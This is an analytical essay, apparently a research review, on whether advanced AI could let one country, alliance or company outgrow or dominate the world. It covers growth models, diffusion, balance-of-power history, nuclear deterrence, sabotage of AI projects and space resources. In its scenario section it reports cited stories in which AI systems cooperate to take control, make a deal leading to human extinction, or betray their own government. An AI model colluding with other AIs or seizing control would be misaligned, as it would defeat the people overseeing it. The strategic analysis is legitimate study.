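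Most economists doubt that growth will accelerate nearly this much. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report, collects their estimates. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American output by 0.9 to 1.6% in total over ten years. Goldman Sachs expects 7% for the world, and a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements gives 20 to 45% for the United States. Even 45% over a decade is less than four extra percentage points of growth a year, close to the 3.8 points in RAND's simulations of an economy that embraces AI agents. Added to ordinary growth of 3%, that would double output about every ten years, so output would grow by a factor of only 2.6 over Davidson's 14-year lead.

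These estimates assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. For the case in which it can do every task, the Council of Economic Advisers cites a 2001 model by Robin Hanson, the economist who argued against runaway projects in the 2008 debate. In that model, output grows by at least 45% a year and so doubles in under two years, which is about as fast as Davidson's argument needs. The low estimates are therefore good evidence only about an economy in which people still do much of the work. Davidson admits that most economists also doubt that AGI itself would speed growth up much, so the different assumptions explain only part of the disagreement.

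Davidson has since studied the conditions for runaway growth with three economists, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). Research normally gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. The paper finds that automation can offset this because advances in one field speed up research in others and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, meaning output heading for infinity, within six years. Given Ord's point about generation times, it seems safer to read this as six years until growth becomes very fast.

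### Why the leader needs more than half of world output

The two blocs in the example are sealed off from each other, but real countries trade, and countries that trade contribute to one another's growth. A country's growth therefore depends on the size of its trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could keep trading with one another and would outgrow it.

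Davidson also thinks a country with 25% of world output could not easily bargain for a larger share. Its negotiating position would be weak because its share would shrink towards nothing if talks broke down, and the obvious fair deal would leave everyone's share unchanged. A country that already produces more than half of world output is in a stronger position, because it can refuse to trade and still outgrow the rest of the world.

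To show that one country might produce more than half of world output, Davidson points to Britain, whose share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. American output is now a third of everyone else's combined. If AI multiplied that ratio by eight, the United States would produce about 73% of the world total. The same multiplication would give China two-thirds.

Britain's rise is a weaker precedent than it looks. It took four centuries and never brought Britain anywhere near half of world output. By Davidson's figures, Britain now produces about 3%, since other countries industrialised too. Its history therefore also suggests that a leader's share falls when other countries catch up.

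An alliance wouldn't need such a rise. Davidson adds up the shares of world output held by the United States (25%), the European Union (15%), Japan (4%), Britain (3%), Canada (2%) and Australia (1.5%) and concludes that they already have more than half. The total is 50.5%, which would fall to 49% without Australia. By his method of converting size into years, a bloc with 50.5% of output growing at 3% a year is only eight months ahead of the rest. For that lead to become 99% of world output, economies would have to double about every five weeks. Since the alliance would be barely larger than the rest of the world, nearly all of its advantage would have to come from better AI.

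### Dependence on foreign suppliers

The equation treats output as a single quantity, but an economy needs thousands of different things, and no country makes all of them. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make the chips. If America stopped trading, it would have to rediscover everything ASML knows before it could produce more.

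Davidson grants that the cost would be large and supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader that produced more than half of world output before the break would still do so afterwards, and if its output doubled every year, it would be back to its old level in 19 months. He thinks the leader would more likely withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a deal that spared it the loss and preserved its lead.

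This reply depends on everyone losing the same proportion. Suppose a leader with 60% of world output falls to a third of its former level while the rest fall only to two-thirds. The leader then has 43%, and the rest of the world is on course to outgrow it. No government would choose to break away before growth had become very fast, because at 3% growth an economy takes 37 years to triple. But a leader that waits until then keeps trading with its rivals in the meantime, and they learn from what they buy.

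### Why diffusion is the strongest objection

Countries behind the technological frontier can copy what the leader had to invent, which is why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century. AI has also spread through copying so far. DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce merely by announcing it with a graph of its performance against the computing it used while answering. Customers can train their own models on the answers they buy, and they can take apart a chip or a robot to copy it. According to Microsoft figures quoted by the Council of Economic Advisers, seven countries have a model among the best 200, and the last of them, Israel, is only 11 months behind the United States.

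A determined government might plug some of these leaks. Davidson's main reason for expecting diffusion is ordinary business, which would be harder to stop. AGI would give the United States an enormous supply of thinking, which is worth most when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, and most of those are in other countries. So American AI systems would direct workers in, say, a German factory, showing them how to use the existing machines to build much better robots. Those robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there, regardless of who kept most of the profit. A single American AI company could keep most of it by charging a monopoly price, but if several were competing, the German owners might keep most of it instead.

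Each such sale makes the seller and the buyer richer. But people elsewhere in the buyer's economy also learn something about the technology, which lowers America's share of future world output, a loss the seller doesn't bear. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to forbid deals that American companies wanted and that would raise American GDP, and it might lose the customers to Chinese AI companies. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this. He also expects many Americans to dislike a policy that shuts out other democracies and makes everyone, including Americans, poorer for a while.

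The Trump administration, however, is "establishing global dominance through technology exports", according to the Council of Economic Advisers. In May 2025, the United States had about 74% of the AI computing capacity in a sample of the world's large clusters. But that November, only 19% of the traffic to ChatGPT, the leading American AI product, came from the United States, so most of its use was already abroad.

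Anthropic (2025) found that people in Singapore use Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for the country's population, and people in Canada 2.9 times, compared with 0.27 times in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria. Anthropic warns that AI could reverse the recent tendency of poorer countries to catch up with richer ones. That would be serious for India and Nigeria, but it would do little to produce a hegemon, because a group of rich countries would still be in contention.

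Davidson sees two ways a leader might still try to stop others from catching up. A small group might seize power in the leading country, use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy, and block every trade that helped foreigners catch up. Or the United States and its allies might extend their existing controls on chip exports until authoritarian countries had no access to AGI. He thinks the alliance is the most likely route but is unsure whether even that would stop diffusion. The alliance would at least include many of the foreign factories. A single country alone would have to shut out its best customers and its essential suppliers at once, so it looks much less likely to succeed.

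### Whether copying would keep up

Diffusion protects the followers only if it is fast enough relative to the leader's growth. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models international agreements to restrain AI, assumes that copying closes a fixed fraction, δ, of the gap each month. If the leader's technology grows at a rate g and the follower does no research, the follower settles at a fraction δ/(g + δ) of the leader's level. When both rates are 5% a month, the follower stays at half the leader's level. If g rises to 50% while copying stays at 5%, the follower drops to 9%, but if copying also becomes ten times faster, it stays at half.

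Davidson and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about which of these would happen. Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argued for a gradual route to dominance. Commenting on Davidson's essay, he argues that spying, leaks and reverse engineering happen at a human pace. If progress in the leading country became a hundred times faster, a rival would still need months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then the product would be obsolete. He also expects fewer leaks, because AI systems would hold the secrets instead of employees who could be bribed.

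Davidson replies that the followers would have AI too. Copiers have more clues to start from than inventors, so he sees no reason why AI should speed up inventing but not copying. Kokotajlo agrees for cases where both sides have equally good AI. But he thinks that at the height of an intelligence explosion, a rival six months behind might do research at something like a hundredth of the leader's speed.

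Kokotajlo had earlier found a flaw in his own case. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage) points out that a lead in time stays constant only if every project keeps its discoveries secret. If the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public discoveries, those discoveries also speed up its rivals, and its lead shrinks dramatically. His argument therefore works only if the leader makes a large share of all progress itself and keeps it secret. He guessed that it would probably be enough for one company to do 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

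By the end of the exchange, Davidson thought it quite plausible that copying would be too slow while AI software was still improving explosively. But he expects the followers to have AI about as good as the leader's soon after that phase ends. If rebuilding the world's industry with robots took many more years, they would still have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the rebuilding to overlap with the software phase, so that by the time the followers had comparable AI, the leader would already own more than half of the industry that mattered for further growth. Whether the followers could catch up depends heavily on how fast robots could build more robots, and neither Davidson nor Kokotajlo has much evidence about that.

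### Whether the winners would split

Davidson's last objection is that a bloc which outgrew the world would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. If a hundred people each controlled 1% of output, 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and 14 of the 26 after that, until only two equal survivors were left. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule that nobody ever forms such a bloc.

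Davidson offers four reasons why they might go ahead anyway. They might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. A shared ideology, such as democracy, might unite them against outsiders in a way that no smaller group could later repeat. They might use AI to make binding promises never to split. If the bloc is one country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away.

He finds the appeals to ideology and to government the most convincing. The appeal to government is sound, but it applies only to a single country, the case that diffusion makes least likely. An alliance would have to rely on ideology or on binding promises. Ideology seems unlikely to hold an alliance together for long, since the authoritarian rivals who gave the democracies a reason to stick together would by then produce a negligible share of world output. A small member with no way to enforce the promises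 would have good reason to insist on keeping its trade with outsiders.

### One company, or one small country

Davidson thinks a single company could also outgrow the world, though it probably won't. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its own research before anyone else, then buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all the world's useful thinking, since AI would do far more of it than people.

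The company would still need more than half of the world's physical capital, which includes factories, machines and power stations. Davidson puts the total at about $400 trillion, four times annual world output. Nobody could buy that much, so the company would have to build it with machines that make more machines, and finish before a rival caught up in AI. If it started with $1 trillion of capital and had nine months, doubling that capital every month would bring it to $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world has. Doubling once a year, which is about what Davidson expected just after AGI, would bring it to only $1.7 trillion.

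He later added a correction that improves the company's chances. The nine months should begin when the company's AI has finished rapidly improving its own software, rather than when the company first has AGI, because that is when rivals start to catch up in thinking. By then the company would have much more capable AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots, so monthly doubling is less far-fetched.

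In the discussion that followed, Davidson also made some of his assumptions less generous, suggesting a lead of about six months and about $250 billion of starting capital. If that capital doubled every month, it would grow to only $16 trillion over the six months, or 4% of the rest of the world's $400 trillion. Reaching the full $400 trillion would require the doubling time to keep shrinking and to average about 17 days. The company might need less than that, because the rest of the world wouldn't devote all its capital to growth. Davidson still thought the company probably wouldn't outgrow the rest of the world, though he found it more plausible than before.

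A leading company would lose less to diffusion than a country would, because it can decide centrally to refuse any deal that helps others catch up. But it would still need firms such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent AI could get around such firms by hacking, hiring away their staff or outbidding them for their suppliers' parts. Davidson doubts this, because the firms keep their secrets in people's heads and on machines without an internet connection, and ASML's factories contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output.

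Kokotajlo argues that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it led the intelligence explosion by years, or possibly months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it. In Davidson's equation, a small economy's size counts heavily against it. One that started with half a percent of world output would have to double every 24 days to equal the rest of the world within six months. Kokotajlo's example is Israel, which would sell software, drugs and entertainment designed by AI and spend the income on minerals and robot factories. He first gave Israel 5% of the world's computing power, but withdrew that version because the United States, with more than ten times as much, would soon catch up. The example works only if the United States is assumed to need another six months to do so.

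Davidson answers that the company that owned the AI would do most of its business outside Israel, because most factories are abroad. Unless the company and the government had merged, Israel would outgrow the world only if the company did so by itself, which raises the same difficulties as the company case. Other governments could also tax whatever the company produced on their territory. Kokotajlo replies that Europeans built mines, railways and factories all over the world in the colonial period, often through peaceful trade, and that local people gained little from having them there. Davidson calls the analogy chilling. His point about taxes holds only while the host country can refuse the company's terms, which depends on force as well as economics.

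## Whether rivals could hold a leading power in check

Davidson left force out of his account of how one country might outgrow the rest of the world, but a government that expected to fall hopelessly behind would have an obvious reason to use it. States have faced overly powerful neighbours for thousands of years, so we can consult that history before turning to AI.

### How earlier bids for dominance ended

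In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the classic reason for expecting rivals to hold a leading power in check. He argued that states must look after their own survival because no authority stands above them. When one state grows strong enough to threaten the others, they build up their own forces or ally against it, and this restores the balance. Waltz thought this pattern held in every century on record.

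Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance after the Cold War would last. If no realistic coalition can match the leader, weaker states waste resources by opposing it and do better by cooperating. In a passage quoted in *Unrest Assured*, he expected no state to be able to take on the United States in any of the underlying elements of power for many decades. *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* concedes that no new great power had yet restored the balance, but predicts in its subtitle the coming end of the unipolar moment.

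China has since become a serious rival, sooner than Wohlforth expected, but mainly by growing fast while trading with the United States. No grand alliance formed to help it. Diffusion seems to have done more than balancing to end American dominance, so a leader that managed to keep its AI from spreading would block the process that seems to have mattered more in the American case.

Much of the evidence for Waltz's theory came from modern Europe. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects studies of seven other state systems, from the Middle East of 900 BCE to the East Asia of 1900. In five of the seven, one power came to dominate nearly all the others: Assyria in the Middle East, Rome in the Mediterranean, the Mauryan empire in India, the state of Qin in China, and later China itself among its East Asian neighbours. In the other two, the Aztecs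 dominated central Mexico but never subdued some of their strongest enemies, and Persia failed to conquer mainland Greece. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that much of the conventional wisdom about the balance of power fails outside Europe. A scholar who had reviewed four books on the subject reached the same conclusion about the stronger versions of the theory in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009).

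Five out of seven shows that hegemony within a region is not unusual, but it isn't a probability, because the editors chose the systems and historians write most about famous empires. How long hegemony lasts varies widely. The Qin dynasty collapsed about 15 years after it unified China in 221 BCE, and the Babylonians and Medes sacked the Assyrian capital in 612 BCE, a few decades after the empire's peak. But Rome dominated the Mediterranean for roughly six centuries, and the book's chapter on East Asia describes a stable hierarchy under China from 1300 to 1900.

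In a companion article, *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), Wohlforth and his colleagues concluded that a balance of power tends to collapse when the strongest state can govern what it conquers and no new powers arrive from outside. AI officials and AI police would make conquered territory much easier to govern. The second condition already holds, because today's system of states covers the whole Earth.

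### Why the nuclear monopoly did not lead to world rule

From 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Its lead looked decisive and it feared its rival, yet it did not take over the world.

One reason is that the monopoly was much weaker than it sounds. The American stockpile was about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948, and crews needed days to assemble each one. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender. Occupying territory would have required troops, and the American armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people to 1.5 million by 1947, while the Soviet army was in the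 middle of Europe.

American leaders also had little wish to rule the world. In 1946, they offered to place atomic energy under an international authority and eventually give up their own bombs, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. And they misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. The CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date, partly because it did not know how much Soviet spies had learned.

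In the late 1940s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should use its atomic monopoly while it lasted to press the Soviet Union to join a world government that would control atomic weapons, and threaten war if it refused. In *Unpopular Essays* (1950), he forecast that, barring something unforeseeable, by the end of the century human life would have ended, civilisation would have collapsed into barbarism, or a single government would hold all the major weapons of war.

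None of the outcomes Russell forecast happened. He did not foresee that two enemies could each build forces able to survive a surprise attack and destroy the attacker, and could then leave each other alone for decades. His forecast was wrong but perhaps not foolish, since the Cuban missile crisis might have ended differently, and we can't infer how likely survival was from one history in which people survived.

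The weaknesses of the American nuclear monopoly apply only partly to AI. Unlike the bomb, AGI could run the factories and provide the soldiers that the United States lacked in 1947. The leaks, the misjudged timing and the reluctance to start a war could still recur. Reluctance is the least dependable of these, because whoever controlled the leading project would have to remain reluctant until a rival caught up.

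### Why a follower might attack before it is too late

A follower may have reason to fight even if both sides would prefer a deal. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argue that this is because the leader cannot bind itself. It can promise to treat the follower well, but once it is much stronger, it has no reason to keep the promise.

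Suppose the two sides are dividing something that yields 1 in every period, and that a benefit in the next period is worth 0.9 of the same benefit now. The whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today. If the follower fights now, it can expect to win half of the prize, at a cost of 0.1 per period:

(0.5 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 4

If the follower waits, it will be too weak to win anything by fighting, so the leader will give it nothing in later periods. The most the leader can offer now is this period's entire yield, which is 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the follower, and it fights because it expects to gain more than that by fighting now.

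If the leader loses the same amount by fighting, the war is worth 4 to it as well, and the two sides together waste 2 of the 10. A permanent even split would give each of them 5.

The result depends heavily on the cost of war but surprisingly little on the odds of winning. At a cost of 0.1, the follower prefers war whenever it has more than a 20% chance of winning. With even odds, it prefers peace only if war costs at least 0.4 per period. So a government may attack even if it thinks it will probably lose, unless the war would be ruinous.

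A guarantee would change this if it still bound the leader after power had shifted. A guaranteed share of 0.4 in every period would be worth 4 to the follower, as much as war. A guaranteed half would have to last 16 periods to match war. If the leader gave up half now and only promised half in future, the follower would have to think it at least 78% likely that the leader would keep its word, and few governments trust a rival that much.

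A treaty doesn't help in the model, because the leader can break it later. The guarantee has to be something the leader cannot take back, such as nuclear forces it cannot destroy, or a copy of its best AI with enough chips to run it. This also helps explain why the United States let the Soviet Union get the bomb. The United States was about to lose an advantage, but it could still defend itself afterwards, so its prospects in a later fight were far from zero.

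In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario with the same logic. China comes to believe that it is permanently falling behind the United States and takes radical action, perhaps by threatening to seize Taiwan. Their precedent is Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which followed American economic sanctions. They note that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and is deeply integrated with the world economy, and that both might restrain it. But even mistaken beliefs about AGI could start such a war, because in the model only the follower's expectation of a later defeat matters.

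### Nuclear retaliation

A nuclear-armed follower can inflict more damage than conquest is worth, even if it would lose the war. Against an opponent with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, the follower's ability to do this would depend on how many of its weapons would survive a surprise attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry that AI could erode nuclear deterrence, for example by finding the submarines and mobile launchers that now survive by hiding. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think nuclear states could probably harden their systems enough to keep a credible threat of retaliation.

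To disarm the follower, the attacker has to be almost perfectly reliable. Suppose that the follower has 400 warheads and that the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, four warheads survive on average, and the chance that none survives is under 2%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.97% chance of destroying each one.

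But the chances may not be independent. One flaw in the command system could disable every launcher at once, and a superintelligent attacker would look for such a flaw. Missile defences would also help the attacker. If they stopped 90% of whatever was launched, the four survivors would score an average of 0.4 hits, and a reckless government might accept that risk. Retaliation is probably the hardest of the existing checks to overcome, but it may fail against an opponent with years of superintelligent research and comparably advanced factories.

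The threat of nuclear retaliation can deter an invasion, but a threat to start a nuclear war because a rival's economy was growing too fast would not be believable. A follower could keep its missiles and its independence while its share of world output shrank towards zero. There would still be no hegemon by the strict definition, since the follower could resist, but it would have very little say in what happened outside its borders.

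### Threats to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to act before superintelligence exists. They propose a deterrence regime called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that bids for sole dominance. A state might start with spying and covert tampering, go on to open cyberattacks on data centres, and bomb them as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose a crash programme to give the United States a monopoly on superintelligence, arguing that China would try to stop it and that its data centres would be easy to find.

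Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the activity most worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They think states can stop one because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, the buildings that house it are too large and hot to put underground easily, and security at most laboratories is lax.

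The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Wildeford and Delaney answer that nuclear deterrence rests on conditions that AI does not meet. Everyone recognises a nuclear attack, sees it coming and knows who launched it. *Colder Wars* adds that isotopes in the fallout would reveal who made even a smuggled bomb. With AI, nobody has settled which step in development should trigger an attack, a developer might hide its work, and a saboteur might never be identified. Sabotage may also fail, since a company can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere.

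Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this comparison applies the wrong standard. MAIM works by pre-emption, as in the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, so nothing has to survive a first strike and the victim doesn't have to know who attacked. They are right about that, but the saboteur also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that America's 2018 nuclear posture review allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

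Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that is harder to answer. A state that gives up its AI project ends up about as badly off as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. If sabotage succeeded 80% of the time, a leader that pressed on would still have a one-in-five chance of dominance, compared with none if it stopped. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the leader would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a good argument that sabotage would gain time, but a weaker argument that the threat alone would make the leader stop.

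A follower may only need to delay the leader. If it is six months behind and delays the leader by six months, it catches up, though it then becomes an obvious target itself. David Abecassis objects that recursive self-improvement might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could react, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years.

Deciding when to act may be harder for rivals than acting fast enough. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled, probably in large part because of AI, but people still direct the research there. A rival that waits for full automation lets the leader keep everything it gains before then, while one that acts earlier has to treat ordinary software development as a threat to its existence and would struggle to persuade other governments of this. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem".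 *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* argues that the uncertainty leaves no stable equilibrium and makes miscalculation more likely.

Theft may be more effective than bombing. A state that copies the leader's model closes much of the gap without destroying anything, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal one if it wanted to. CNAS recommends that Washington prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first, and run an exercise on when the United States should intervene to stop China from building it.

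These measures work best against a project that is not yet superintelligent. Once the leader has superintelligent AI guarding its networks and finding spies, theft and sabotage become much harder. Missiles might still reach a data centre, but by then the leader might have many data centres and better defences. Rivals would therefore have to act early, while people still disagreed about how dangerous the project was.

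### Chips, coalitions and the leader's own government

The leader also depends on machines and materials that it does not make. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. An embargo by the Netherlands, Japan or Taiwan would stop the leader from adding advanced chips, but its existing chips would keep working. If most progress in an intelligence explosion came from better software, those chips might be enough to reach superintelligence. The leader could then look for other ways to make chips, though it would still have to build and equip the factories. An embargo could therefore set the leader back if imposed early, but might have little effect if imposed late.

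The countries that control these choke points are mostly American allies. Their control is a strong check on a Chinese project, and is already being used as one, but it is a weak check on an American project because Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence and is unlikely to cut off American access. Pavel and colleagues stress that the United States doesn't control the supply chain alone, so it needs its allies to deny China the means to build AGI. If those allies joined the leading project, nobody outside it would have comparable leverage over it.

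Middle powers could also combine. The United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so a coalition of everyone else would in principle be formidable. But each country would prefer to leave the burden of stopping the leader to others, since all would benefit. The leader can also offer each member a separate deal. Qin's rivals formed several alliances against it, and its ministers broke them up with bribes and private bargains. Qin then conquered the six remaining states one at a time within about ten years. A superintelligent negotiator should be better at breaking up coalitions than Qin's ministers were.

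In their Forethought note on AGI and world government, MacAskill and Hadshar recommend that the leading project offer outsiders major benefits and credible reassurance about their sovereignty, to make theft, reckless haste and military strikes less likely. Generous terms would also weaken any coalition against the project. The reassurance is harder to provide, because the commitment problem undermines promises of this kind. The benefits would be more convincing if they left outsiders with their own chips, models and weapons, but the project would then give up some of its lead.

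If the leader is a company, its own government can take it over. This should work well as long as officials understand what the company has built without relying on its AI. It works less well if the most capable models stay inside the company, as Anthropic's have, or if the army and the intelligence services already run on them. A successful takeover makes a corporate hegemon less likely, but it does not protect other countries, because the advantage passes to the government.

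### The argument that the first AGI project becomes a world government

MacAskill and Hadshar give the main argument that these checks could fail, though they present it as unfinished. It starts inside the project. If developers can make AI follow their intentions, somebody has to decide whose intentions it follows. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the last word, including on any change to the AI's written constitution. The board would then control all the project's AI systems and any systems those AIs build.

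The next step in the argument is a large intelligence explosion, in which AGI soon leads to superintelligence. That would give the project a decisive strategic advantage unless other actors quickly stopped it. The argument concludes that the project would at some point be deciding what happened to everyone else. It might hand power back by releasing its models or giving them to elected leaders, but that would be its own choice. Nobody has to plan a conquest, and MacAskill and Hadshar describe the project as growing into a world government "organically".

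They consider this outcome more likely if AI progress is very fast, if it continues long enough to produce vastly more capable systems, and if the project can achieve it without relying on outsiders. Nobody knows whether these conditions will hold, they say, but the evidence does not rule them out. A government project is more likely than a private one to reach this position, and a coalition of governments is more likely still. They also say that bottlenecks might slow progress and let competitors catch up, an AI that nobody controls might take over, or the world might coordinate its response.

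The argument is valid, but it shows only that a hegemon could emerge, which is all it is meant to show. Most of the disagreement is over the condition "unless other actors quickly stopped it". To see how much the conditions matter, suppose that controllable AI, a very large explosion, independence from outsiders and a failure of every check each had a 60% chance. If the four were independent, the chance of all of them would be 13%. They are not independent, since a faster explosion also leaves rivals less time to react, so the chance would be higher than 13%, though it could not exceed 60%.

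Two of the conditions also conflict. A coalition of governments would be the hardest project to stop, but it takes longer to form and has more people who might leak its secrets or object to its plans. A single company can move fastest but is the easiest to stop. So the project best placed to dominate the world is probably not the one most likely to reach superintelligence first. A state might solve this by taking over the leading company, if it recognised the right moment to do so.

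### What scenario exercises and forecasts add

Published scenarios cover almost every outcome. Pavel and colleagues sort theirs by how many actors develop AGI and who gains from it.

| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several developers** | A coalition of democracies leads | A second Cold War between the United States and China | AGI spreads to companies, criminals and radicals | A treaty restricts AGI after an accident, and both powers cheat |
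| **One main developer** | "The New '90s": American primacy | China spreads its influence while the United States turns inward | AI systems cooperate to take control | China acts to reverse a growing American lead |

The eight scenarios draw on interviews with 26 experts and were chosen for their impact, regardless of how probable they were. The number of scenarios that share an outcome is therefore no guide to its likelihood, but the assumptions behind them are informative. In "The New '90s", other countries are more than a year behind the United States in building AGI and years behind in using it. The United States relies little on foreign suppliers, and its rivals cannot steal or copy enough to catch up. Even then, the scenario is named after a decade in which Russia could have destroyed the United States. In the corresponding scenario for China, its primacy rests on surveillance exports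 and foreign investment, and the United States remains independent. Neither country becomes a hegemon in the strict sense. Of all the actors in the eight scenarios, only the group of AI systems clearly comes close.

The second Cold War scenario comes closest to a balance of power. It requires that AGI remain so expensive that only two countries can afford to develop it, and that neither stops the other from getting it. Pavel and colleagues do not expect it to be safe, because each side would fear falling behind and would have autonomous weapons that might clash by mistake.

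*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, tells one story with two endings. China steals an American model but remains slightly behind as AI takes over the research. In one ending, both countries keep racing, and their AI systems make a deal with each other that leads to human extinction. In the other, the Americans slow down to make their AI trustworthy, the Chinese AI betrays its own government, and the world ends up with a federal government under American control. The rivalry ends in both cases, largely because *AI 2027* assumes that AI improves so fast that a lag of a few months is a huge gap, and because it has AI systems do the bargaining. Readers who expect slower progress have little reason to accept this result.

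Numerical forecasts are scarce, and the one in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* depends mostly on a guess about how dangerous a race would be. Other exercises start from different assumptions about the technology. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a scenario in which AI stops short of general intelligence, so the question would not arise. A Canadian workshop described in *AI National Security Scenarios* advised governments to prepare for the full range of possibilities, including superintelligence within five years.

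Exercises with human players are better evidence of how governments might react. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe a simulated crisis they ran six times for RAND. Participants playing advisers to the American president learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. Those who believed that the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

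If real governments behave the same way, a widespread forecast of hegemony would itself make sabotage and war more likely. Fear of AI could instead make conflict less likely. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds accumulating risks, such as misuse and loss of control, to game-theoretic models of the race and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation. Sarah Kreps, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that faster development could make the rivalry more stable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to focus on avoiding disaster instead of trying to win.

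The players in RAND's exercise could not tell whether a company's claim to have built AGI was true or whether China's timetable was realistic, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly. A real government without that ability might attack a rival that posed no threat, or fail to act against one that was about to become unstoppable.

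## Whether control of space resources would settle the matter

A country could survive every threat described so far, keep its independence on Earth, and still become insignificant, because nearly all the energy and material within reach is in space. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the Earth catches less than half a billionth of that. The Earth's cross-section is 1.3 × 10¹⁴ square metres, while a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance has an area of 2.8 × 10²³ square metres.

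| | Power (watts) | Multiple of present human use |
|---|---|---|
| Present human use | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 9,000 |
| A thousandth of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²³ | 19 billion |
| All of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 19 trillion |

A power that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would have about two million times as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun. Its rivals' nuclear missiles could still reach its cities, but not its machines orbiting near Mercury. If it surrounded the Sun with these machines, it could also control how much light Earth received.

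### Making a lead permanent, or making it bigger

In his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Davidson makes two claims about space, the first being that taking resources there could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose two blocs have equal land, minerals and sunlight on Earth, but better technology lets the leader produce 90% of their combined output. Once the leader reaches the limits of technology, the follower can catch up by copying, and each bloc ends up producing about half. But if the leader has meanwhile taken 90% of the solar system's resources, it stays ahead even after the follower matches its technology. This can happen without cheating or fighting if each bloc takes resources in proportion to its strength at the time.

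Davidson's second claim is that space could enlarge a lead, but only if the contest for its resources is winner-takes-all. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of space resources, especially if other countries realised that letting it have everything would put them at its mercy. Settling space would then preserve existing shares without creating a hegemon. Davidson thinks a winner-takes-all contest is plausible but doesn't try to determine whether it would happen. He suggests that rivals might stand aside if the leader could credibly commit to respecting their sovereignty, though it would be difficult to make such a commitment credible.

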